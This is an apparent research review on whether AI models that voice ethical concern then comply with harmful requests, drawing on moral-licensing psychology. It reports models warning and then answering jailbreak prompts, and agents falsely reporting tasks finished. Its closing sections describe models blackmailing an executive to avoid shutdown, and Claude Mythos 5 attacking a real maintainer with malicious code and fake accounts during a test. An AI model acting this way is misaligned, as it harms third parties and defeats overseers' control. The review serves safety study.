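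The reversal was statistically clear in all three studies, but it comes from comparing good memories with bad ones, so the outcome-based result could be moral cleansing instead of licensing. The second and third studies included a neutral group, who described a typical Friday, and no other group differed significantly from it. With 20 to 30 people in each group, the studies could easily have missed a real licensing effect.

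The cheating study also had students rate themselves against the person they wanted to be. Recalling a good deed raised this rating whichever mindset they were in, from 4.3 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, but recalling it increased cheating in one mindset and reduced it in the other. So a better self-image doesn't by itself determine whether people behave worse.

In *Patterns and Evolution of Moral Behavior*, Barque-Duran, Pothos and colleagues (2016) used the same method to induce the mindsets in two online experiments. Participants rated how likely they were to do something helpful, from 1 to 7. The reversal appeared in one experiment, which had 200 participants. In the other, which had 206, the averages followed the same pattern but the reversal was not significant. This is partial support at best, and both experiments measured stated intentions rather than donations or cheating.

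The researchers also ran a separate experiment in which 104 people recalled nothing and averaged 4.0. In the successful experiment, outcome-based participants averaged 4.5 after a bad memory and 3.8 after a good one, so most of the gap came from people who recalled doing wrong. Only the 0.2 drop after a good memory would count as licensing, and chance could easily produce it in a group of about 45. The comparison is also rough because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two experiments.

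Each person in these experiments made five choices in a row. People keeping a moral balance should have alternated between generous and selfish answers, but the balancing disappeared after the first choice. Barque-Duran and colleagues report that participants stayed consistent when reminded of their mindset before each choice. However, this result depends on excluding 84 of the 206 participants because their first answers went against the prediction, and the full sample led to a different conclusion. The exclusion leaves the more generous people in one group and the less generous in the other, so their later answers would differ even if the memories had no effect.

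For a model, the two theories predict that the style of the ethical paragraph matters. A trace that weighs the benefits of answering against the harm to a particular person is concrete and outcome-based, so it should be more likely to license a harmful output. If the trace states a general rule about privacy instead, the model should be more likely to act consistently with it. Experimenters could write and insert both kinds, but a difference in their effects would be hard to interpret, because "Never help anyone read another person's messages" is a more direct reason to refuse than a list of harms and benefits. The rule could therefore reduce harmful compliance more even if neither paragraph licensed anything.

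### People who reason about ethics for a living

All of these experiments test a few minutes of moral thought. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust studied people who think about morality habitually, by comparing ethics professors with other professors. In *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014), they bring together measures ranging from voting records to litter left at philosophy conferences. They also sent professors more than 3,000 emails that appeared to come from students. Ethicists answered 62%, other philosophers 59% and professors in other fields 58%, differences that could be due to chance.

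Across 17 measures combined, bad behaviour appeared in 20.8% of observations of ethicists and 21.1% of observations of other philosophers. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 points against them. Conference behaviour and emails dominate the total, but weighting every measure equally gives a similar result, with 30.1% for ethicists and 31.0% for other philosophers.

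In the best-known exception, 8.5% of relatively obscure ethics books that were off library shelves were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of similarly obscure books in other areas of philosophy. This is weak evidence for moral licensing, because with 17 measures, roughly one should reach significance by chance, and the libraries' records don't show who had the books.

The survey results on meat resemble the behavior of a model that warns about a request and then answers it. Sixty percent of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors. The ethicists' stricter views didn't clearly change what they ate. But licensing would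 mean that those views led them to eat more meat than they otherwise would have, and these figures are not evidence of that.

Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, consider several explanations for the overall result. Moral reasoning may mostly justify what people were going to do anyway. It may improve conduct on the few issues an ethicist studies but lead to lapses on others through moral licensing. People with weak moral intuitions may be drawn to ethics and use reasoning to make up for them. Or reasoning may improve behaviour about as often as it produces "toxic rationalization", their term for constructing an argument for an act one would otherwise have avoided. They don't choose among these explanations, and the data can't distinguish between them.

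The studies have other limits. Professors chose their own fields, so the groups may have differed from the start. Most of the measures cover minor matters that were easy to count, and some rely on professors' own reports. Schwitzgebel and Rust noted in 2014 that all the research had come from their own group. Schönegger and Wagner have since repeated the survey in German-speaking universities, and Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* quotes their conclusion that ethicists held stronger moral views but did not behave differently.

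By analogy with ethicists, a model trained on a lot of moral philosophy might state stricter moral views without refusing harmful requests more often. The analogy is much weaker for the effect of a single paragraph of moral reasoning, because ethicists could behave like everyone else on average and still be affected, for better or worse, by what they were just thinking about.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

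A model's ethical deliberation usually contains reasons to refuse the request, whereas a remembered good deed is not an argument about the choice that follows. Rotella and colleagues found similar effects when the two tasks concerned the same area of conduct (0.17) and different areas (0.23), but even tasks in the same area rarely involve arguing against the act that comes next.

An effect that lasts for only one choice in people might persist through a model's whole answer. When Barque-Duran and colleagues had people answer trivia questions between choices, the influence of the original memory soon faded. But a paragraph that a model writes normally stays in the text it uses to compute every later word.

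The most serious difference is the audience. If licensing depends on reputation, a hidden trace is one of the least likely places to find it, because the trace may have no reader and a model that starts each conversation fresh may have no reputation to protect. Licensing is more likely to follow a warning in the reply, which the user reads just before the harmful instructions.

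## Does a record of good conduct make a language model behave worse?

In the most direct test so far, a record of good conduct made small language models slightly more likely to behave well. This is moral consistency rather than licensing. La Cava and Tagarelli gave each model a character with one past act, then had the model choose what the character would do in a new situation. The design resembles experiments in which people recalled a good deed, and it includes the neutral comparison needed to detect licensing.

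### Alex and the €30 credit

In one item from the MoralLedger benchmark, the prompt tells the model that it is Alex. A record of Alex's behaviour last week has a single entry, "having an opinion", which counts as neutral. A utility company has now credited Alex with €30 by mistake. The error is obvious and easy to correct, and Alex can return all of the money, return half or keep everything. The model must answer with one letter. Other versions replace the neutral entry with a good or bad act and leave the rest unchanged.

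The past acts come from Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday behaviour with human moral ratings. La Cava and Tagarelli kept 360 acts on which at least 80% of raters agreed, split equally between good, neutral and bad. They used a language model to write 120 decisions about matters such as returning money, helping a friend or sharing out work. Three other models then ranked the options in each decision. All three put the intended moral option first in 98 cases, and a single model caused every disagreement in the other 22.

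La Cava and Tagarelli asked each question three times, rotating the labels, because language models can favour a particular letter whatever it stands for. Returning all the money was option A in one run, B in another and C in the third, and they averaged the three. They computed the probability the model gave to each letter instead of collecting its answers. This method detects shifts too small to change the most likely answer. If a model gave 70% to returning all the money after a neutral record and 74% after a good one, the effect would be +4 percentage points, whereas licensing would make the effect negative.

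The test covered eight models whose weights anyone can download. They have between 1 and 9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The figure before the B in each model's name is its parameter count in billions. The table shows how the record changed the probability of the moral choice, in percentage points.

| Model | Good vs neutral record | 95% interval | Bad vs neutral record | Good vs bad record |
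|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +9.7 | 2.6 to 17.8 | −5.6 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.1 | 0.9 to 7.6 | −1.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.8 | −2.0 to 10.1 | −0.5 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.3 | 1.2 to 5.7 | −1.9 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.2 | 0.1 to 6.6 | −2.2 | 5.3 |
| Ministral 8B | +1.8 | 0.6 to 3.0 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.9 | −0.4 to 2.4 | −1.5 | 2.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.3 | −0.1 to 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.1 |

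A good record raised the probability of the moral choice in every model, by 3.4 points on average, and the interval excludes zero in five of them. Given the intervals, there could still be a licensing effect of up to 2 points in Qwen and up to 0.4 points in OLMo 2 7B, but larger effects fit the data poorly.

The gap between good and bad records ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 points and was statistically significant in five models. As in the human experiments, this gap is a poor measure of licensing because it combines the effects of good and bad acts. In Ministral, both kinds of record shifted the model towards the moral choice, so the gap was small even though the good record had a clear effect.

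### More good deeds, and some bad ones

Under the moral credits account, several good deeds should have a stronger licensing effect than one. La Cava and Tagarelli tested records with three entries, replacing the neutral entries with good ones one at a time. In five models, the odds of the moral choice instead rose with every replacement. In Gemma 2 9B, each good deed after the first roughly doubled those odds.

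Bad deeds had less effect, even in threes. In Ministral and Qwen, however, the odds of the moral choice went up as bad deeds accumulated, which La Cava and Tagarelli describe as compensation. It would be the counterpart of moral cleansing in people. The evidence for it is thin. After a single bad deed, the interval for Ministral runs from −0.1 to 2.0 points, and the shift in Qwen showed up in the odds but hardly at all in the probability. (Odds can change a great deal when a choice is already almost certain. Going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies them by ten.)

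Some agents do write about making up for bad acts. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) simulated agents that could tap a forbidden power grid to survive. One agent, running a much larger Qwen model, reasoned that it would feel guilty about this, so it would plan to use the power to help others later. That sounds like moral credits, except that the good deed is promised rather than already done. But the agent might have tapped the grid even without making the promise.

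### Whose good deed, and was it the goodness that mattered?

Licensing is supposed to depend on one's own good deeds. La Cava and Tagarelli therefore attributed the same good deed to another named person, while Alex still made the choice. This weakened the effect in four models, so the effect depends partly on who did the deed. But in three of those four, the other person's deed still made the moral choice more likely, with more than half the effect of Alex's own.

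Pleasant events unrelated to morality also raised the odds of the moral choice in three of the eight models. Good deeds had a larger estimated effect in all eight, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. Part of the apparent moral consistency could therefore be a general effect of positive text.

The model may also be inferring what sort of person Alex is. Someone who learns that a stranger gave blood last week will probably expect the stranger to return extra change. That guess would be sensible even if moral licensing were real, because blood donors may be more honest than average to begin with. Human experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people, who already have characters of their own, to do a good deed or a neutral task. Alex's character comes only from the prompt, so changing the record also changes that character. We would therefore expect a positive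 result in MoralLedger from a model that predicts people well, which makes the result weaker evidence about whether the model's own good conduct would affect what it does next.

### Changing the model from the inside

La Cava and Tagarelli also looked for the effect inside the models. As a model processes text, each layer represents the text so far as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers after good records and after neutral ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal state that separates good records from neutral ones. They could then give a model a neutral record and add this direction to its internal state, or subtract it, without changing the prompt, a technique called steering.

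Steering by adding the direction had a larger effect than a good record in seven of the eight models. In one refund decision, adding the direction at the same strength after a neutral record raised Llama 3.1 8B's probability of returning all the money from 72% to 92%, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 54%. A similar direction taken from pleasant but morally irrelevant events usually had less effect. This is better evidence than the prompting results that the models represent something about moral conduct.

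However, steering can't help decide between consistency and licensing. La Cava and Tagarelli could add the direction at many places in each model, but they kept only those where adding it made the moral choice more likely on a separate set of items and subtracting it made that choice less likely. This rule was reasonable because they wanted a reliable control, but it would have excluded any direction that produced licensing. On 200 decisions from another collection, adding and subtracting the direction had the intended effects in five models but the opposite effects in OLMo 2 1B.

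MoralLedger also differs from the case of a model that writes about privacy and then explains how to spy on a partner. Its models were small and answered with a single letter, without a reasoning trace. They read about a character's conduct and wrote no ethical deliberation of their own. Keeping €30 is selfish, but no user asked for harmful help, so the experiment didn't test whether a good record can override a model's training to refuse.

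### Essays about Vladimir Putin

In one study of a larger model, the model wrote the earlier text itself. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would show a pattern that psychologists associate with cognitive dissonance. People who write an essay against their own view often move towards the essay's position afterwards, especially if they feel they chose to write it. The usual explanation is that the conflict between their belief and what they have just written is uncomfortable, and changing the belief reduces the discomfort.

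In the first experiment, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution, a topic in statistics. The researchers told the model that it could choose which kind to write but that one kind would be more useful. The model then rated Putin on four questions, with instructions to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. Compared with the statistics essays, favourable essays still raised its ratings by d = 2.16 and critical ones lowered them by d = 1.80.

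Comparing those effects with the far smaller ones in the human literature is misleading because d depends on the spread of scores. In human experiments, that spread comes from disagreement between people. Here it comes from repeated runs of one model, which presumably differ much less, so even a modest shift in the ratings can give a huge d.

A second experiment, with 900 runs, tested whether having a choice mattered. Some prompts let GPT-4o nominally choose which kind of essay to write, as before, and others ordered it to write one kind. Ratings moved further when it had the nominal choice. Lehr and colleagues suspected that the essays were better in that condition, so they had another model rate their quality, but adjusting for quality made little difference. They concluded that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, though they left open how closely the mechanism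 resembles the human one.

The averages suggest a less striking interpretation, because the ratings moved about three-quarters as far in both directions when the model had no choice as when it had one. People usually change their attitudes little when ordered to write. Lehr and colleagues accept that a simpler process may explain part of the shift, since favourable text tends to lead to more favourable text.

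Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, argue that nothing more is needed. They repeated the first experiment three times, and in half of the runs the user supplied the essay instead of the model writing it. The ratings followed the essay in every version. Since nobody has to justify an essay that somebody else wrote, dissonance is a poor explanation for that result. The experiments did not vary whether the model had a choice, though, so they leave the most surprising finding unexplained. For that finding, the paper relies on the general observation that small, arbitrary changes in a prompt can have large effects on a model's output, and an order is a different prompt from an offer of choice.

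In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered that they had described mimicry of human dissonance and had explicitly denied that their results indicate sentience. They also presented new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

For moral licensing, the direction of the effect matters more than whether GPT-4o has anything like a self. Both sides found that later answers moved towards the earlier text. If ethical deliberation worked the same way, writing a paragraph about the harm of spying would make a model more critical of spying. But Lehr and colleagues measured stated opinions on the essay's subject, and a model could rate spying as worse after writing the paragraph and still give instructions for spying.

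### Does it matter who wrote the text?

Other work on GPT-4o found that the source of a text can matter a lot, although the critics' result suggests that it makes little difference. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and recorded how strongly each model favoured one option over the other on a seven-point scale. They then presented each dilemma again with a position the model had not preferred, described as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o switched to this position in 91% of trials when the prompt attributed it to the model itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI.

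Much of this depended on the word "your". On a smaller set of dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted 81% of the positions introduced with "Note that your previous answer was", but only 13% when the prompt kept "Note that" and dropped "your". These results don't contradict those of Cummins and colleagues. An essay's arguments may influence a model whoever wrote them, while a bare number on a scale gives it little information besides the label.

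Newer models were much less influenced by earlier answers presented as their own. GPT-5.4 adopted only 12% of these positions, and the gap between positions attributed to itself and those attributed to another AI was 5 points, compared with 74 for GPT-4o. A current model may therefore be less likely than GPT-4o to stay consistent with its earlier moral statements. That weakens one source of moral consistency, but it doesn't produce licensing.

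Language models also do not always reproduce human attitude change. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, a 2026 study, simulated three classic experiments with language models as participants. Some of these participants made decisions through steps based on a psychological theory, such as cognitive dissonance. Those without a built-in theory showed no attitude change in any condition. Whether a model acts consistently with its past seems to depend heavily on how the experimenter sets up the task.

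### Long exposure to bad conduct

MoralLedger's bad records were a few words long and had little effect. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested much heavier exposure in *Bad company corrupts good morals*. They showed ten models negative stories, then asked them multiple-choice questions about whether various acts were morally wrong. A hundred of the stories were first-person accounts of homicide adapted from real cases, and another 200 covered everyday wrongs such as deception and violations of privacy.

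Most models did worse afterwards, with average drops of 12% to 31%. After the homicide stories, for example, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 49% and Mistral 7B's fell from 53% to 39%. First-person stories lowered performance more than third-person versions of the same events, which fits the MoralLedger finding that a character's own record can matter more than somebody else's.

Moral consistency would predict that reading about bad conduct makes models worse, but this comparison cannot establish that because the other models had read no story. Any long, irrelevant text might have distracted the models, and a fair test would include neutral stories of the same length. Stricter judgement can also lower accuracy. Yu and colleagues report that GPT models and DeepSeek-V3.2 became more tolerant of mild wrongdoing, while others, including Mistral 7B, started to condemn harmless behaviour.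 This classification needs some caution because it includes two Qwen models that are missing from their list of tested models.

Yu and colleagues also looked at advice, which is closer to harmful compliance. One model, when asked about dividing property in a divorce, normally answered that couples should divide it fairly and follow the law. After stories about hidden assets and courts that failed vulnerable people, it answered that fair division "exists mostly on paper" and suggested using trusts and company restructuring to protect assets before negotiations began. This is a chosen example and doesn't measure how often answers get worse, but it does show a worse answer to the same request.

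The stories complicate the licensing hypothesis. A paragraph about how stalkers use access to a partner's phone is ethical deliberation, but it also describes bad conduct. If a model became more willing to help after writing it, the cause could be the description of stalking rather than the model's expression of concern.

### The older charge of hypocrisy

Before these studies, researchers had asked whether models live up to the values they state. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two questionnaires from moral psychology. In one, respondents rate how much abstract considerations such as fairness matter in deciding what is right. In the other, they rate how wrong each of 68 concrete violations is, such as an athlete taking a shortcut to win a marathon. Someone who calls fairness highly relevant but sees nothing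 wrong with the shortcut is a hypocrite by the study's definition.

Both models answered reasonably consistently within each questionnaire, but their answers to one contradicted their answers to the other. People are generally more consistent, since the values they endorse in the abstract tend to predict which violations they condemn. The study tested an early generation of models, and two others it included, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, failed to give valid answers.

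Nunes and colleagues didn't test whether stating a value changed a model's later judgment, so the mismatch between the two is not evidence of licensing. Both questionnaires also collect only opinions, and a model that condemns cheating in its answers may still help someone cheat.

Researchers have since studied what models do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a two-week trial by Shapira and colleagues in which twenty researchers worked with AI agents that could send email and run commands on a computer. In several cases, the agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed they had not.

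## How often do models voice ethical concern and then comply anyway?

When a reasoning model gives a harmful answer to a prompt designed to trick it, it has usually noted the harm first. Mao and colleagues found this in nearly 80% of the harmful answers they analysed, and in 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. Licensing could explain this, but the share could be just as high if voicing concern made harmful answers less likely. That would happen if the model voiced concern about almost every harmful request and refused most of them.

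### Counting self-jailbreaks

Mao and colleagues took 2,000 harmful queries from WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic prompts for testing models against jailbreaks (requests worded to get around safety training). They divided each reasoning trace into three stages. In the risk awareness stage, the model either recognizes that the request could do harm or fails to. In the risk analysis stage, it assesses how serious the danger is and what the user probably wants. In the response strategy stage, it decides whether and how to answer. For the request about the partner's phone, the trace might contain a sentence about stalking, then speculation about why the user is asking, then a plan for the reply.

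A separate language model judged whether the final answer was harmful, and another judged whether the first stage explicitly identified a risk. A harmful answer counted as a self-jailbreak if the tested model had identified the risk and then overridden its own assessment. Otherwise it counted as a failure to recognise harm. Self-jailbreaks outnumbered failures of recognition in every model tested.

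The classification seems fairly reliable. Two human experts checked 200 samples, and their judgements about self-jailbreak correlated with the automatic ones at 0.83 and 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave harmful answers to 41.5% of 2,000 WildJailbreak queries when it reasoned first, and to fewer with its reasoning switched off. If it voiced concern before about 80% of the harmful answers it gave after reasoning, then it noted the harm and complied anyway on roughly a third of all the queries. That rate is very high, but the prompts were written to defeat safety training and the model was released in 2025, so the rate is a poor guide to how a current model responds to an ordinary user.

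Some of these cases may not strictly be self-jailbreaks, because jailbreak prompts often include an innocent cover story. If a prompt presents the request as research for a novel and the model concludes that the user is a novelist, the user supplied the justification. Mao and colleagues classified traces by whether the model overrode its first judgement, regardless of where the justification came from.

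### What the refusals would add

The share of harmful answers that follow concern can mislead. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model receives 1,000 harmful requests. It voices concern about 900 and complies with 180 of those. It voices no concern about the other 100 and complies with 45. Concern then precedes 80% of the harmful answers, even though the model complies less often when it voices concern (20%) than when it doesn't (45%).

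| | Requests | Harmful answers | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern voiced | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| No concern voiced | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Total | 1,000 | 225 | 22.5% |

Of the 225 harmful answers, 180 (80%) follow a voiced concern, about the share that Mao and colleagues found. Yet the model complies less than half as often when it voices concern as when it doesn't. Most harmful answers follow a voiced concern only because the model voices concern about nearly everything.

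Now suppose the model voices concern about 600 requests instead of 900, and 180 of its 225 harmful answers still follow concern. It then complies with 30% of requests after voicing concern and 11% without. The share of harmful answers that follow concern is still 80%, but compliance is now more common after concern than without it. Interpreting the 80% therefore requires knowing the share of all traces that contain concern. Concern is associated with less compliance if that share is above 80%, and with more if it is below.

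The threshold is higher for DeepSeek-R1. Concern would have to appear in more than 93.7% of its traces to be associated with less compliance. That is possible when every query is harmful, but only if the model rarely misses a well-disguised one.

Even the full table doesn't show whether voicing concern changed how often the model complied. The 100 requests that raised no concern may be the best disguised, and the model might have answered 45 of them whatever it wrote first. It voiced concern about the other 900 and complied with 180 of them (20%). Suppose it would have complied with only 135 (15%) if it had written a neutral paragraph instead. Voicing concern would then have raised compliance by five percentage points, which is a licensing effect. A reader of the table would guess the opposite, because the model complied much less often when it voiced concern.

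### How models override their own concern

Mao and colleagues read traces by hand and then classified the self-jailbreaks of five models, cases in which the models reasoned their way into complying. In 57% to 59% of cases, the model gave a warning but answered anyway. In 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the user's intent as innocent, which the researchers call benign reframing. In the other 2% to 5%, complicated or contradictory conditions in the prompt led it to a faulty conclusion.

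In the example of the partner's phone, a model using benign reframing might decide that the user is only worried about the partner's safety. A model that warns but answers might still think the access is probably abusive, yet add a line about consent and explain how to get into the phone. For DeepSeek-R1, warn-but-answer accounts for 57% of the self-jailbreaks and therefore about 53% of all its harmful answers.

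Warn-but-answer most resembles licensing. Under the moral credits account, people who feel licensed still regard what they do as bad, and a response with a warning still presents its content as dangerous. Benign reframing is closer to rationalisation because it recasts the request as harmless.

A simpler explanation for the warnings is that the model may treat a disclaimer as a safety measure, like the label on a bottle of bleach. This is usually a mistake, since a controlling partner, for example, can skip the line about consent. But it would explain why the model complies without any need for moral licensing, because the model would be treating the warning as a solution to the problem.

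The shares are very similar across the five models, but the models are not independent. Three belong to the Qwen3 family, and one of the others learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. They may have learned to add warnings from similar training text.

Mao and colleagues also used their diagnosis to design a remedy. In one version, they kept the part of each trace in which the model recognised the risk, rewrote the analysis and the plan to lead to a safe answer, and trained the model on the result. On 250 WildJailbreak prompts, Qwen3-32B's rate of harmful answers fell from 35.2% to 3.2%. So a model can learn to voice the concern and then act on it. The result doesn't rule out a licensing effect in the original model, because training on safe endings could overcome whatever caused the harmful ones.

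### Where the harm starts in a trace

In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave one of 16 labels to each sentence in 1,018 harmful reasoning traces. The traces came from four open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and contained 56,931 sentences. Ten labels mark harmful steps, such as planning the task, supplying technical detail or arguing that a rule doesn't apply. Three mark safety-preserving steps: noting a risk, citing a law or policy, and suggesting a safer alternative. The other three are neutral.

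Harmful steps made up 69% of the sentences and safety-preserving ones 8.5%, but each trace still contained nearly three mentions of a risk on average.

Eight people labelled 691 sentences from 13 traces, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full set using instructions and human-labelled examples. To check Claude's labels, Kakkar and colleagues compared how often each label appeared in the two sets. The frequencies were close, but they could have been close even if Claude had mislabelled many sentences.

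For each trace, Kakkar and colleagues then found the first sentence that planned or supplied something harmful and looked at the five sentences before it. Twelve traces never reached harmful content. In about 70% of the rest, those five sentences contained no safety-preserving step and nothing that excused or enabled compliance. They call these direct transitions.

This may be compatible with the finding that most harmful answers follow a recognised risk, because the two studies examined different parts of the reasoning. Mao and colleagues asked whether the model recognised a risk in the opening stage, while Kakkar and colleagues looked only at the sentences next to the harmful content. For example, a model might mention stalking in its second sentence, restate the request and consider which phone the partner has over the next seven, and begin to plan the instructions in the tenth. If a harmful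 answer followed, Mao and colleagues would count a self-jailbreak, but Kakkar and colleagues would count a direct transition because the remark about stalking falls outside the sentences they examined.

A warning can also come too late to count, because planning a harmful task is enough to mark the start of the harm, and models often begin planning almost at once. Kakkar and colleagues reproduce a trace about a telephone scam in which the harm starts at the third sentence. The model first calls the script educational in the 32nd sentence, and supposes in the 33rd that the user might be a writer. By then it has worked out most of the scam, so these excuses can't explain why it started planning.

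The two projects also define concern differently. A sentence about whether the user has malicious intent counts as neutral in HarmThoughts, but Mao and colleagues' judge might well label it as identifying a risk. Ethical deliberation, which Kakkar and colleagues define as weighing moral considerations without reaching a decision, also counts as neutral, so a trace could go from moral reasoning to harmful content and still count as a direct transition. But such sentences are only 1.3% of the total, so they probably don't account for much of the 70%. Different models and prompts may explain some of the remaining gap.

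If voicing concern led models to produce harmful content immediately afterwards, concern should be common just before the harmful content begins. The 70% figure is mild evidence against such an immediate effect, but it doesn't rule out a slower one.

### Labels that depend on the ending

HarmThoughts can't test the licensing hypothesis because almost all its traces end in harmful outputs. Kakkar and colleagues started with 4,358 traces that an earlier project had rated for safety, set aside the 2,341 safe ones, and sampled from the other 2,017. In many of the safe traces, the model may have voiced the same concerns and then refused. Without those traces, we can't compare how often concern led to refusal with how often it led to compliance.

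A model that gives an excuse for complying doesn't always comply. In an example from Kakkar and colleagues, a user asked Google's Gemma 2 9B about trapping wild birds. The model first accepted that the user's interest was educational, but then refused, citing injury to the animals and the laws that protect them.

The label for a warning also depends on what follows it. A statement that an activity is illegal counts as risk acknowledgement if the model then refuses, and as performative safety if it then gives harmful content. These labels therefore can't be used to test whether performative safety leads to harm, because by definition it always does. Kakkar and colleagues designed the labels to describe how a harmful trace unfolds, and they are useful for that. A test of licensing would need labels from people who had read the trace only as far as the warning.

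Kakkar and colleagues' definition of performative safety also assumes that the model has already decided to comply when it writes the disclaimer. They describe the disclaimer as a "permission structure", which sounds like licensing, but a disclaimer written after the decision can't have caused it. A reader can't tell from the words alone when the model decided.

Measuring a model's internal state could help show whether it begins to settle on an answer before it finishes a warning. These models process text from left to right, so their state during a warning reflects only the text up to that point. If that state reliably predicted whether harm would follow, the model had probably begun to settle on its answer by then. Kakkar and colleagues found that sentences noting a risk and sentences overriding a refusal corresponded to almost unrelated directions in the models' internal states. But this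 may partly reflect wording, since the first kind of sentence stops at the risk and the second turns towards compliance, often with a "but". A more informative test would compare the model's state during identically worded warnings, some followed by harmful output and some not.

### When the reasoning looks harmless

A model can also do the reverse of a self-jailbreak, giving a harmful answer after reasoning that contains nothing alarming. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, call this an escape. They ran 15 reasoning models on about 41,000 prompts each and had two language models score every reasoning trace and every answer on twenty safety principles, from 1 for no concern to 5 for a severe violation. A trace or answer counted as unsafe if its worst score, averaged between the two judges, was at least 4. They counted a response as an escape when only the answer was unsafe.

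Escapes were rare. They made up 0.03% of prompts, or about a dozen cases each, for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The highest rate was 1.69%, or nearly 700 cases, in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's model. These figures are not comparable with those from WildJailbreak because Li and colleagues included everyday conversations among their sources and divided by all prompts rather than by harmful answers.

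The definition of an escape requires only that the reasoning look harmless, so an escape is not necessarily a case in which a model reasons ethically and then misbehaves. In the main example, a user asks for recipes that might exist in the world of a video game. The model, GLM-Z1-9B, reasons about the game's setting and sorts possible recipes into categories, then gives an answer that includes instructions for real weapons. In the published excerpt, the model never expresses any concern that could have licensed the answer.

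Many self-jailbreaks would not count as escapes either. If a model objects to a request and then works out the harmful details in its trace, both the trace and the answer are unsafe. An escape would involve ethical concern only if the model discussed the ethics in its trace, decided to answer and left the dangerous details for the reply. Li and colleagues' rates don't separate such cases from ones like the video game example, so they give neither a minimum nor a maximum for how often models voice concern before complying.

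They also counted leaks, in which the model works through harmful details in its trace and then gives a safe answer. Leaks were more common than escapes in nine of the 15 models. In one leak, a model considered several practical aspects of poisoning someone, then refused and directed the user to emergency services.

### Agents that judge an act wrong and do it

AI agents can do harm without a user asking for it. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed sixteen models from several developers in fictional companies, where they could read and send email. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then sent the threat.

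In these runs, as in warn-but-answer responses, the model objects and then acts anyway. But Anthropic illustrated this sequence with excerpts, and the blackmail rates include runs regardless of what the model wrote beforehand. Neither shows whether models that called the plan unethical were more or less likely to carry it out.

More recently, in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created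 fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why the model had done it. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue from each edited summary, with simulated tools to prevent damage, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

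With about four additions indicating that the victim was real, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it continued attacking in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. The size of this gap between what models said and what they did depended on the question, though. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in three models, all from Anthropic. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked in the runs they examined, but they suspect this was partly because it recognised that its conduct was being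 tested.

This is strong evidence that a model can judge an act harmful and still do it, but licensing can't be the explanation. Mythos 5's answers and attacks came from separate continuations of the same summary, so the answers could not have influenced the attacks. The result is closer to the older charge of hypocrisy, except that Järviniemi and colleagues observed conduct instead of comparing two sets of opinions. They could test for licensing by leaving the model's answer in the text and then letting the model resume the task.

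Models wrote explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. For most models, at least half of these runs contained no such reasoning. Ethical concern seems less common here than in the answers Mao and colleagues studied, perhaps because an agent working on a long technical task has less reason to stop and consider the request than a chatbot that has just received a suspicious question.

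When the models did consider the harm, they often added that the people or systems involved were simulated. Mythos 5 gave bad reasons for this claim more often than any other model. For example, it concluded that a project's maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

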